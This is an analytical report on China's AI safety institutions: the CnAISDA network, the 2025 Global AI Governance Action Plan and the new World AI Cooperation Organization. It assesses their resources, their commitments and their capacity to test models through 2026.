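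CnAISDA's tie to the government is less clear. Fu said in Paris that China had established the network "with government support", but did not say which agency had given it. The first official confirmation came in July 2025 from Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at the NDRC, China's economic planning agency. Carnegie had already named the NDRC as a possible sponsor. Huo's statement is decent evidence for that guess, but it does not show that the NDRC supervises or funds CnAISDA. A year later, it was still unclear which Chinese agency was responsible for AI safety, according to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech*. The candidates were the CAC, the NDRC "or somebody new".

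### What it has done

After Paris, CnAISDA did little in public for more than five months. Its next major event was a three-hour session on development and safety at WAIC on 26 July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main forums or plenaries to focus explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about loss of control, along with Yao, Xue, Huo and a vice-mayor of Shanghai.

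Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, probably gave the most telling speech. He warned that people could use advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chinese professors had given similar warnings for years, but Yu runs an institute that tests models and advises the industry ministry. At the same session, CAICT reissued a set of voluntary safety commitments for companies, now with CnAISDA's backing.

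CnAISDA hosted several other panels at the 2025 conference. They touched on systemic risks from AI agents and technical verification (ways to check that others are keeping an agreement). Many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an autumn 2025 update by the Carnegie authors in AI Frontiers.

The association's latest known event was a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, held in Shanghai on 18 July 2026 during that year's WAIC. More than 70 people attended, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). They included conference delegates from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies.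 This range of attendees is useful for a body whose main job is dialogue, and the closed format may have allowed franker talk than a public plenary.

Yao opened the evening by dividing the risks of frontier AI into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". He called for open methods and for evaluations that others can reproduce. This comes close to the publication test set out earlier, though CnAISDA has not published any evaluations for others to reproduce. The new benchmarks Yao presented came from a Tsinghua team, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for rating how mature an organization's safety practices are. The participants also discussed the proper role of AI safety research institutions, which was evidently still an open subject seventeen months after the launch.

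### What it has of its own

In June 2025 and again in the autumn, Singer and colleagues found no separate staff, research teams or budget, and no Chinese version of the website. In July 2026 the network still described itself as a "collaborative network" and a "platform for dialogue", without mentioning a secretariat or money. Tsinghua clearly does much of the organizing, so the network may have acquired some administrative help without announcing it, but there is no public evidence of a team that could test a model.

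CnAISDA's known output consists of the initiative, the reissued company commitments and the events. This excludes test results from its members, who were already producing them before it launched. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, had a database of more than 40 Chinese AI safety evaluations before the launch.

The table applies the six tests of safety capacity to CnAISDA and its two best-known counterparts.

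| Test | CnAISDA | British institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff and money | None known | Over 100 staff in 2025 | Small budget, high turnover |
| Access to models | Only through its members | Yes, with developers' cooperation | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
| Checkable results | No evaluations of its own | Publishes testing tools and guidance | Published some evaluations, then reportedly paused in June 2026 |
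| Effect on releases | None known | No power to block | No power to block |
| Independence | Members include model developers and ministry institutes | Government body that relies on developers for access | Government body, increasingly close to the White House |
| Use beyond one country | Brings experts together | Free software that others use for tests | Technical guidance that other institutes build on |

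CnAISDA is weakest on the first three tests. On usefulness abroad, it has no product for foreign institutes comparable to Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used in its own testing.

One objection is that this comparison measures capacity in the wrong place. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes a Chinese system that spreads safety work across laboratories, universities and standards bodies, much as China does in semiconductors and quantum technology. Triolo thinks foreigners may have been wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was. In his view, Shanghai builds the technical systems for evaluation, while Beijing decides which risks matter.

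This is a fair defense of the Chinese system but a weaker defense of CnAISDA. Even in a distributed system, someone has to compare results, agree on methods and report problems to regulators. CnAISDA would be a natural place to do this, since it already has testers and policy advisers under one name. Triolo himself says that combining these strengths into a trusted national capability for independent evaluation is still a challenge.

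### A mouthpiece or a platform?

The case for calling CnAISDA a mouthpiece is strong. It launched at a foreign summit with an English-only website, and its main known events since then have taken place at the conference where China presents its AI diplomacy. Its founding text places more demands on other countries than on its own members. Geopolitechs called it a loose network whose significance was questionable without resources or authority. Carnegie's more sympathetic assessment, from the autumn of 2025, said CnAISDA had taken "little substantive action" on potentially global risks.

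Even as a mouthpiece, CnAISDA has had mixed success. It attracts foreign experts and officials, but it has not brought China into the international network of institutes. In September 2025 Geopolitechs expected the planned world AI organization, WAICO, to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle abroad, but that has not quite happened. Two days after WAICO was founded, CnAISDA was hosting its Shanghai dialogue, and it still described itself as representing China in exchanges with other countries' safety institutes.

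Singer and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading. They expect the network to matter mainly by giving its members more political capital. An official title, a conference plenary and meetings with foreign counterparts could help Yao, Xue and Zeng get a hearing from Chinese leaders. As early evidence, they cite a Politburo study session of April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. At WAIC in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

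It is hard to credit CnAISDA for either statement. The expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not one of CnAISDA's eight founders. Three months later, Zheng warned at WAIC that AI able to direct its own training could develop beyond human control. Chinese leaders were evidently also hearing about this risk through channels other than CnAISDA.

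The warnings have had less visible effect on the companies that build the models. Graylin, who spoke to people at Chinese laboratories during the 2026 conference, found that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities and that they mostly treated safety as compliance with the rules. His contacts close to the regulators described safety mainly as security and control of information.

The evidence supports calling CnAISDA a "mouthpiece", though a few of its leaders seem to want it to be a "platform". If it closed, its members could keep testing models. Yao, Xue and Zeng would lose a government-backed title and a regular occasion to warn officials about catastrophe, but all three had found ways to warn them before 2025.

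## What does China's Global AI Governance Action Plan commit anyone to?

The Action Plan does not bind anyone. It lists thirteen things that governments, companies and researchers around the world could do together, only one of which is mainly about safety. No country signed the plan, and it assigns no body to carry it out. China has since done some of what the safety provisions describe, but mostly through work that began before the plan.

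The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) names the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) and its attached "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" as the publisher. A conference cannot make rules, spend public money or give orders to ministries. Concordia AI thought the plan's practical impact was uncertain, partly because the central government had not issued it directly. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), an opinion article in China Daily, credits the plan to China and "global partners", but the plan's text does not name any.

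The Chinese government adopted the plan as its own position abroad. Four days after publication, China's representative at the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General, and the UN circulated it as a General Assembly document (Spanish version: United Nations, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, 2025). Circulation did not require other governments to agree with the plan or reply to it.

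### One safety action out of thirteen

The preamble lists six principles: AI for good, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. The table sorts the plan's thirteen actions by main subject.

| Main subject | Actions | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Development and use of AI | Seizing opportunities (1), innovation (2), use across industries (3), open-source ecosystem (5), use by the public sector (9) | 5 |
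| Infrastructure | Power, networks, computing and data centers (4) | 1 |
| Data | Supply of high-quality data (6) | 1 |
| Capacity building | Help for developing countries (12) | 1 |
| Energy and environment | Efficient, "sustainable" AI (7) | 1 |
| Rules and institutions | Standards (8), the UN's Global Digital Compact (11), governance that includes companies and researchers (13) | 3 |
| Safety | Governance of AI safety (10) | 1 |

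Eight of the thirteen actions are therefore about development, infrastructure, data or capacity building. This count slightly understates the plan's attention to safety, because five other actions (5, 8, 9, 12 and 13) also contain a safety provision. But Liu, who admires the plan, also considers the development principle central to it.

The plan does not mention frontier models, biological weapons or loss of control, even though speakers at the same conference, including the head of CAICT, were warning about these dangers. The closest term it uses is "controllability".

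### The safety provisions

The next table shows who would have to act on each main safety provision, by when and with what money. Its verbs come from the Chinese text, Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025).

| Provision | Verb | Who would act | Deadline | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and respond to them | Carry out (开展) | Unnamed | "Timely" | None |
| Manage AI by category and tier | Explore (探索) | Unnamed | None | None |
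| Risk testing and evaluation system | Establish (建立) | Unnamed | None | None |
| Threat information sharing and emergency response | Advance (推进) | Unnamed | None | None |
| Research to make AI more interpretable, transparent and safe | Increase (加大) | Unnamed | None | More investment, no amount |
| Tracing of AI services to prevent misuse | Explore (探索) | Unnamed | None | None |
| Safety guidelines for open-source communities | Clarify and implement (明确和落实) | Unnamed | None | None |
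| Security standards | Speed up (加快推进) | Standards bodies and industry | None | None |
| Safety checks on AI in public services | Conduct (进行) | Every country's public sector | "Regularly" | None |
| Platforms for mutual recognition of safety tests | Encourage (鼓励) | Leading AI countries | None | None |
| Safety cooperation in specific fields | Encourage (鼓励) | AI companies | None | None |

The official English version sounds more like a promise than the Chinese version does, because nearly every sentence in action 10 begins "We need to". The Chinese sentences have no subject, which is normal in Chinese policy writing. The "we" could mean China, the conference or humanity, but humanity is probably the best guess because the preamble calls on "all parties" to act.

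The plan's provision on risk testing uses one of the firmer verbs, "establish", but is only a single clause. It leaves open whether each country would build its own testing system or all would share one, whether models would be tested before release, and what should happen when a model fails. A regulator could satisfy it with a set of questions about political content.

Tiered management means stricter requirements for riskier systems, so a medical chatbot would face more checks than a photo filter. The plan contains only a call to "explore" this approach and does not define any tiers.

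The provision on threat information is clearer in Chinese. It calls for mechanisms for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies, while the English version omits the word "mechanisms". Neither version specifies whether governments would warn one another or companies would report to their own regulators. The difference would matter most for open-weight models.

The provision on standards has the most obvious route to real work, because it names three existing organizations: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. But it also most plainly shows the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". The foreign ministry's English version refers to standards on "security, industry and ethics", while Concordia AI's summary of the same clause uses "safety".

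Mutual recognition would let one country accept another's test results, so developers would not have to repeat the tests. It is the plan's most interesting safety idea, and it is addressed to leading AI countries, which must include China. But it appears under capacity building, in a list with joint laboratories and training programs for developing countries. Its purpose there is to help countries with few testers of their own, not to let rival powers check each other's models.

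### Where the text came from

Much of the plan was already familiar. Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) calls it the "normative foundation" for what followed. The Initiative gave equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety or security), according to the Chinese text in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025). It also advocated risk-based assessment, which the 2025 plan repeats.

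In a passage of the Initiative that MIRI quotes, China supported UN discussions on establishing an international institution to govern AI. The 2025 plan instead backs two narrower UN bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the same conference, but the plan does not mention it.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity building by consensus. According to a Fudan University team led by Yao Xu, 143 member states co-sponsored or supported it (Yao 2026, in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*). Days later, at WAIC in July 2024, Shanghai's party secretary announced a "Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance" (Concordia AI 2024). Of the four texts, the UN resolution is the only one that other governments formally adopted, and it deals with capacity building, on which China had found far more international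 agreement than on restraining AI.

### The American plan of the same week

The US AI Action Plan also put growth first. *From innovation to deployment* (Wu, 2025) contrasts the American emphasis on innovation with the Chinese emphasis on large-scale use. On safety, the American plan was narrower, but it assigned a body, CAISI, to test frontier models. The Chinese plan called for countries to recognize each other's safety tests and build a common framework, but didn't assign anyone to carry this out.

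Comparing the two plans is somewhat unfair to China, because the American plan was a program for US agencies while the Chinese one was an appeal to the world. A closer Chinese equivalent would be the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines, which call for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Chinese ministries have more reason to follow those guidelines than to follow a conference document, because the guidelines come from the central government.

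### The documents of July 2026

A year later, Chinese ministries issued plans in their own names at WAIC, including an action plan for AI cooperation and development from the NDRC and other departments. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives, which cover data, computing power, open source, applications, talent, rules and standards, safety governance, and AI for the common good. Safety is again only one item among several. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) interprets the plan as a to-do list for WAICO, although the plan does not name the organization. The language about other countries remained soft. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan "encourages" them to build open-source communities together.

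The industry ministry guided a separate plan on international AI ethics governance, which includes tiered risk prevention. This plan at least has a body responsible for it, as the ministry will work with international organizations to carry it out, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). The plan promotes technologies for explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy and reducing bias, which are useful but mostly not aimed at catastrophic risk.

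The CAC, with other organizations, proposed an initiative on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The initiative mainly aims to make agents from different countries work together, through common methods of identification, interfaces and communication rules. It also asks for cybersecurity and ethical safeguards from design to operation. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) notes that it is not binding. Even so, the CAC, a regulator with real power in China, was now proposing safeguards to other countries.

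The conference itself published a Chair's Statement with fifteen points, the full text of which is in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Four of the points are mainly about safety or security, compared with one of thirteen actions the year before. They are also more specific:

- AI must always remain under human control.
- Leading AI companies should develop models prudently, build in guardrails and deploy frontier models safely, because advances in AI could threaten power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure.
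- Agents need clear limits on their authority, and people must be able to trace what they do.
- Countries should prevent misuse by terrorists and organized crime, and set up global mechanisms for crisis management.

This is a change in emphasis. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a similar shift in Xi's speech at the conference and links it to Chinese models approaching the frontier. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, however, doubts that Chinese leaders yet mean the same thing by "loss of control" as the international AI safety community does.

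The Chair's Statement also leaves some provisions largely unchanged from 2025. It still proposes to "explore" tiered management, and its call for faster work on security, industrial and ethical standards nearly repeats the earlier one. Like the Action Plan, it sets no deadlines and promises no money for safety.

### What has China carried out?

Tiered management has made the most visible progress inside China. In September 2025, the CAC's standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It sorts AI risks into five levels, from low to "extremely serious", by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that TC260 was also inviting experts to help write a national standard for grading AI applications. But work on the framework was probably well under way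 before the Action Plan appeared, because version 1.0 had already introduced the idea of grading AI systems in 2024 and version 2.0 came out only two months after the plan.

Emergency response has a similar history. By late 2025 China had an AI emergency response standard and a new clause on AI in its Cybersecurity Law (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*). Both are domestic measures and do not create a channel for warning other countries.

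International testing is still at the proposal stage. According to Tanner and colleagues, CAICT launched an initiative at an ITU summit in Geneva in July 2026 that asks organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. This is the closest match for the 2025 plan's proposal of shared testing platforms, but it too is only an invitation. Ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to promote the launch of an AI safety network that would cover safety assessment, early warning and emergency coordination. If the network starts work, it could carry out several of the plan's provisions. CAICT has also led work on ITU standards for model platforms and code generation, though these are far from tests for dangerous abilities.

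The two UN bodies that the plan supported, a scientific panel and a dialogue, now exist. The panel presented its first report at the dialogue's opening session in July 2026. The Action Plan probably deserves little credit for this, because UN members had already committed to the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. China helped by supporting the two bodies, as did many other countries.

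China offers specific numbers on capacity building. A workshop in Shanghai in October 2025, the third of its kind, brought together 38 people from 21 countries. World Internet Conference (2026) presents these workshops as carrying out the 2024 UN resolution, which is more plausible than attributing them to the 2025 plan. In 2026 China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and cooperation centers with six regional groups. It also promised to promote MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system, in 30 countries. MAZU debuted at WAIC 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025).

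Friendly accounts of the plan's first year show the same imbalance. The Fudan team describes a move from principles to projects, and divides China's recent work into multilateral cooperation, open-source models and capacity building, with no separate heading for safety. The team also counts commercial ventures, such as Tencent's investment of more than $150 million in cloud services in Saudi Arabia, which the company might well have made without the plan. A People's Daily article, translated as Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), gives figures for training and weather warnings, but on safety it credits the Action Plan only with making "safety and controllability" a core principle.

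### Can a non-binding text still matter?

The best evidence that such texts influence Chinese agencies comes from the 2023 Initiative. Eleven months after Xi proposed it, TC260 published the first version of its safety framework, saying its purpose was to implement the Initiative (TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024)). Version 2.0 followed a year later, and Concordia AI reported on a version 3.0 in September 2026. The framework is not binding either, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks version 2.0 could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. A speech or declaration can therefore lead to a framework, then a standard, and eventually requirements for companies. According to Geopolitechs, the CAC is in no hurry to issue new binding rules and keeps its influence through these framework updates, which makes non-binding documents more important in China than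 they might look from abroad.

A less flattering explanation is that an agency already planning to write a framework will cite the leader's latest initiative because doing so takes no effort and makes the work harder to oppose. The Initiative carried Xi's name, while the Action Plan carried only a conference's. Wu finds that the plan's promises of inclusiveness lack "operational substance" and that its international commitments have no concrete mechanisms behind them. Graylin and colleagues reported that a year after the plan came out, regulators were still focused mainly on controlling information.

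The sceptics have the better case on the Action Plan itself. None of the safety measures taken since July 2025 clearly depended on it, and the domestic ones had earlier origins. The plan may have helped a little by making it acceptable for Chinese institutions to raise shared testing and emergency response with foreigners. CAICT's proposal in Geneva is consistent with this, though CAICT was testing models and writing standards long before the plan.

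Xi's 2026 speech is more likely to change what developers have to do. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects this to lead to more pre-release testing and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release.

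## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and what can it do about safety?

WAICO is an intergovernmental organization through which China and 37 other countries (as of November 2026) plan to work together on AI. Safety is one of its stated aims, but the work announced so far is mostly training people and spreading the use of AI. China was still setting it up in November, and it has no known staff who could test a model.

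### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at WAIC on 26 July 2025, the day China released its Action Plan. The charter was not yet public. Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Such guidelines could have been real safety work if, for instance, they had specified which dangerous abilities developers should test for, but they are not among the priorities WAICO has since announced.

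Xi Jinping himself promoted the proposed organization on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. The audience included leaders of several rich countries with their own AI safety institutes, but none of those countries had joined by August 2026. Of the 20 APEC economies other than China, only Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei were members by then.

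Preparations became more visible the following June, when the Chinese government presented a white paper on global governance. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) relays an invitation to "all parties" to take part. CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster, described the project as a response to developing countries that wanted to narrow the gap in digital technology and AI.

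Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's WAIC opened. Several sent senior politicians, including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also attended. But many guests at the conference did not sign. *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai government, 2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony, but Thailand was not on that summer's membership list.

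Eight more countries joined within weeks. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July in the presence of an assistant foreign minister, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats already in Beijing signed for the other three. Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also joined. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members but did not name the newest one, Xinhua reported.

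A signature usually shows that a government intends to join a treaty, and ratification or acceptance then makes the treaty binding on it. China completed this step first, when the National People's Congress Standing Committee approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision dated 6 November 2026. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026). No other acceptances are known so far.

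In the same November statement, Guo said that China would keep working to get the organization running. WAICO therefore had a treaty, a host city and the backing of 38 governments, but little institutional structure. Economic Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, presents China's ratification in under four months as proof of urgency. That is quick for a treaty, but China's ratification was also the easiest to get, since China proposed the organization and will host it.

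### What the agreement sets up

WAICO has two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The Council can also create subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any state may join. The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, so Britain or Japan could observe without accepting the obligations of membership.

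This observer rule suits governments better than the people who test models. As SESEC describes it, a company, university or private research group could not become an observer in its own right. A government AI safety institute could presumably attend as part of its country's delegation. CnAISDA would likewise have to participate through China's delegation or a working group.

SESEC links to the agreement's full text but does not report how the Council votes, how members share the costs, or how many countries must ratify before the agreement takes effect. Each of these rules affects how far WAICO could act independently of China:

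- If the Council needs consensus, any member could stop an unwelcome safety project. If a majority is enough, the 13 African members could have considerable weight.
- If China pays most of the budget, the Secretariat will find it hard to publish an unfavorable report on a Chinese model, whatever the voting rules are.
- If only a few ratifications are needed, WAICO could start work while most of its founding members are still going through their own procedures.

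SESEC also reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership. Choosing a diplomat from the Chinese foreign ministry as its first head would suggest an organization built around summits and projects, while choosing a scientist with a record in testing would suggest that someone wanted it to do more than that.

### Where safety comes in

According to the ministry, the agreement makes WAICO an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance on AI. The ministry describes safety as a direction in which AI should develop. The table classifies the main provisions that mention safety or risk, or that could be used for safety work, as aims, tasks or duties. An aim describes a desired result, a task gives the organization something to do, and a duty would require members to act.

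| Provision | Described by | Kind | What it could mean for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, orderly development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Aim | Supports safety work without requiring any |
| Reducing risks, and promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI | SESEC | Aim | Covers both accidents and deliberate attacks, but names no particular danger |
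| Respect for national sovereignty | SESEC | Principle | Could make it harder for outsiders to inspect a member's models |
| Carrying out the UN's Global Digital Compact | SESEC | Task | Indirect, through UN work on AI |
| Creating subsidiary bodies and working groups | SESEC | Power of the Council | Could produce a group on testing or incidents |

The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, lists similar objectives for the organization in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), including safe and ethical AI and wider access to AI technologies and services. None of these accounts describes a requirement for members to test models, report accidents or keep dangerous systems off the market.

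Suppose a laboratory in a member country finds in testing that a popular model gives useful help with making a pathogen. A treaty with safety duties might require that country's government to warn the other members within a fixed number of days, and might require them to restrict the model. Under WAICO's known provisions, the government could tell the Secretariat, tell only its own regulator, or tell no one. The Secretariat could not demand the test results, and it has no known team that could repeat the test.

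The international network of AI safety institutes has no power over model releases either, and countries joining a new organization seldom give it power over their companies at the start, so this weakness is not specific to China. But the network has members that test models and have already produced joint guidance. WAICO lacks the duties of a strong treaty, and it also lacks the technical work that would make it useful without them.

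The Council's power to set up working groups is probably the most promising provision for safety. Without renegotiating the agreement, members who care about dangerous models could propose a small group to compare tests or agree on what counts as a serious incident, and see which others joined. No such group has been announced.

### Training, trade and weather warnings

SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is capacity building, which means helping developing countries use AI through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second is matching supply with demand. For example, a health ministry that wants software for reading X-rays could find a company or laboratory that offers it. The third is supporting the United Nations.

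When he opened WAIC on 17 July 2026, Xi separately promised 5,000 training places over five years, the MAZU weather warning system for 30 countries, and centers for applying AI. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists six partners for the centers: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional groupings of Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean.

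China made these promises and can keep them without WAICO. Countries also don't seem to need WAICO membership to benefit. India is outside WAICO but belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and 13 of the African Union's 55 members were in WAICO by August. The pledges may well make WAICO more attractive, as evidence of what cooperation with China brings, but they should not be counted as WAICO's achievements.

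| Planned work | Whose plan | Is it safety work? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy exchanges, training and joint research | WAICO | Only if the subjects include testing, incidents or safeguards |
| Matching suppliers and users of AI | WAICO | No, unless suppliers have to show test results |
| Support for the UN | WAICO | Partly, because the UN's AI work covers risks |
| 5,000 training places | China | Depends on what the courses teach |
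| Six regional application centers | China | Mostly no; their stated purpose is application |
| Weather warnings for 30 countries | China | No; it uses AI to protect people from storms |

The flood warnings in the last row make people safer from the weather, not from AI. A warning that arrives in time saves lives, and for a poor coastal country it may be worth more than any evaluation of a frontier model. MAZU would still raise a modest safety question, since a country that relies on it needs to know how often it misses a storm.

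Training is the pledge with the most room for safety work. The organization has promised about 1,000 places a year, enough for roughly 26 workshops the size of the one that brought 38 people to Shanghai in October 2025. It is unclear from the published descriptions what the courses will teach. If even a tenth of the participants learned how to test a model for dangerous behavior, several developing countries could gain their first government evaluators. Courses on using Chinese chatbots in public services may be valuable, but they would add nothing to safety capacity.

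Matching AI suppliers with users could increase safety risks at first, because it is meant to get AI into more hospitals, ministries and factories, often in places with few people who can check it. WAICO could improve safety by requiring a recent test report from every supplier before listing its product. Buyers could then compare the reports, and developers would have a commercial reason to have their products tested. WAICO could make this a condition of using the platform without creating a treaty duty, but it has not announced such a condition.

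### Who belongs, and who could do the testing?

| Region, as SESEC groups them | Members in August 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | 13 |
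| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia | 3 |

A Chinese science exchange center, cited by SESEC, estimates that these 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Ordinary population figures put their share of the world's people closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40% of the group's population. Population is a poor measure of capacity for testing, which depends more on a small number of specialist teams.

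The list includes no G7 country and no European Union member state. India, which has its own safety institute, is also absent, as are Singapore and South Korea, the two Asian members of the international network that might have seemed most likely to connect the groups. As of mid-2026, only Kenya was listed as a member of both WAICO and the network.

A serious test of a frontier model needs people who understand both the model and the danger, such as virologists or hacking specialists. It also needs computing power, a secure place to work and, ideally, access to the model before release. Developers grant this access to governments they trust or have to obey. Among WAICO's members, only China has a large group of leading AI developers and several institutions that already run such tests. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities.

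If WAICO opened a testing center tomorrow, most of the experienced evaluators, the methods and probably the computers would therefore be Chinese. Even if the results were correct, they would be hard to use as an independent check on Chinese models, which are the ones many members are likely to adopt. American developers would have little reason to give an unreleased model to a Shanghai center run by an organization whose members include Russia and Iran.

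Members other than China could still contribute language skills and local knowledge that the existing institutes often lack. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English or Mandarin may comply when someone asks in Swahili or Amharic, and evaluators in Nairobi or Addis Ababa are better placed to test for this. They can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. They could also record how AI fails in their own schools, clinics and banks. This work is cheap compared with tests for biological weapons, and it would give poorer members results that China does not already have.

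Kenya could matter more than its size suggests, because it has access through the network to shared methods for choosing benchmarks and recording results. It could propose that WAICO use them too. This would be a lot to ask of one government, and Kenya would need the staff and the political interest to do it. But borrowing published methods is much easier than getting the United States and China to agree on new ones.

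### WAICO and the United Nations

WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is not a UN body. The UN's own arrangements go back to the Pact for the Future, which member states adopted in September 2024. On 26 August 2025, a month after Li proposed WAICO, General Assembly Resolution 79/325 set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

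The panel assesses evidence. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, it covers AI's capabilities, risks and effects, and promises to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. The Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss what to do, but neither the panel nor the Dialogue can order a developer to change a model.

In principle, this leaves WAICO with a sensible role. Scientists on the panel could identify a risk, governments could discuss it at the Dialogue, and WAICO could run the training or joint research that follows. SESEC's third priority, under which WAICO would help carry out the Global Digital Compact, suggests such a role. But neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry describes a formal channel between the panel and WAICO. Without one, the two could easily work on different problems.

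WAICO's role also overlaps somewhat with the UN's. Its purposes include "global governance", and Xi wants countries to align their rules and technical standards. If 38 governments agreed on standards in Shanghai and then brought them to Geneva as a bloc, WAICO would shape the UN's discussion as well as support it. Blocs routinely do this at the UN, and rich countries also coordinate beforehand. Such coordination would matter for safety mainly if the standards dealt with control of information and left out dangerous capabilities.

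Guterres told the Shanghai conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of the initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also warned that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and said that every nation needed a seat. Chinese state media present this as an endorsement, which is fair. But the principle that every nation needs a seat would also count against letting WAICO set rules for everyone, since more than 150 UN members had not joined it.

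In November 2026 Guterres called for a global framework on AI. WAICO could help poorer countries prepare to negotiate one, or deliver the training that the framework would require. It is a poor candidate to supply the framework itself, because a framework on catastrophic risk would have to cover both American and Chinese developers, and the United States is not in WAICO and has rejected global governance of AI.

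### A seat for poorer countries or a channel for Chinese influence?

Supporters' best argument for WAICO is that it gives developing countries more representation. Economic Daily complains that AI is advancing quickly while its governance is fragmented and developing countries have far too little say. The point about developing countries is hard to dispute. The international network of institutes has one African member and none from Latin America, whereas WAICO has 13 from Africa and five from Latin America. WAICO may be the first AI organization in which governments such as Zambia's or Mozambique's help make the decisions.

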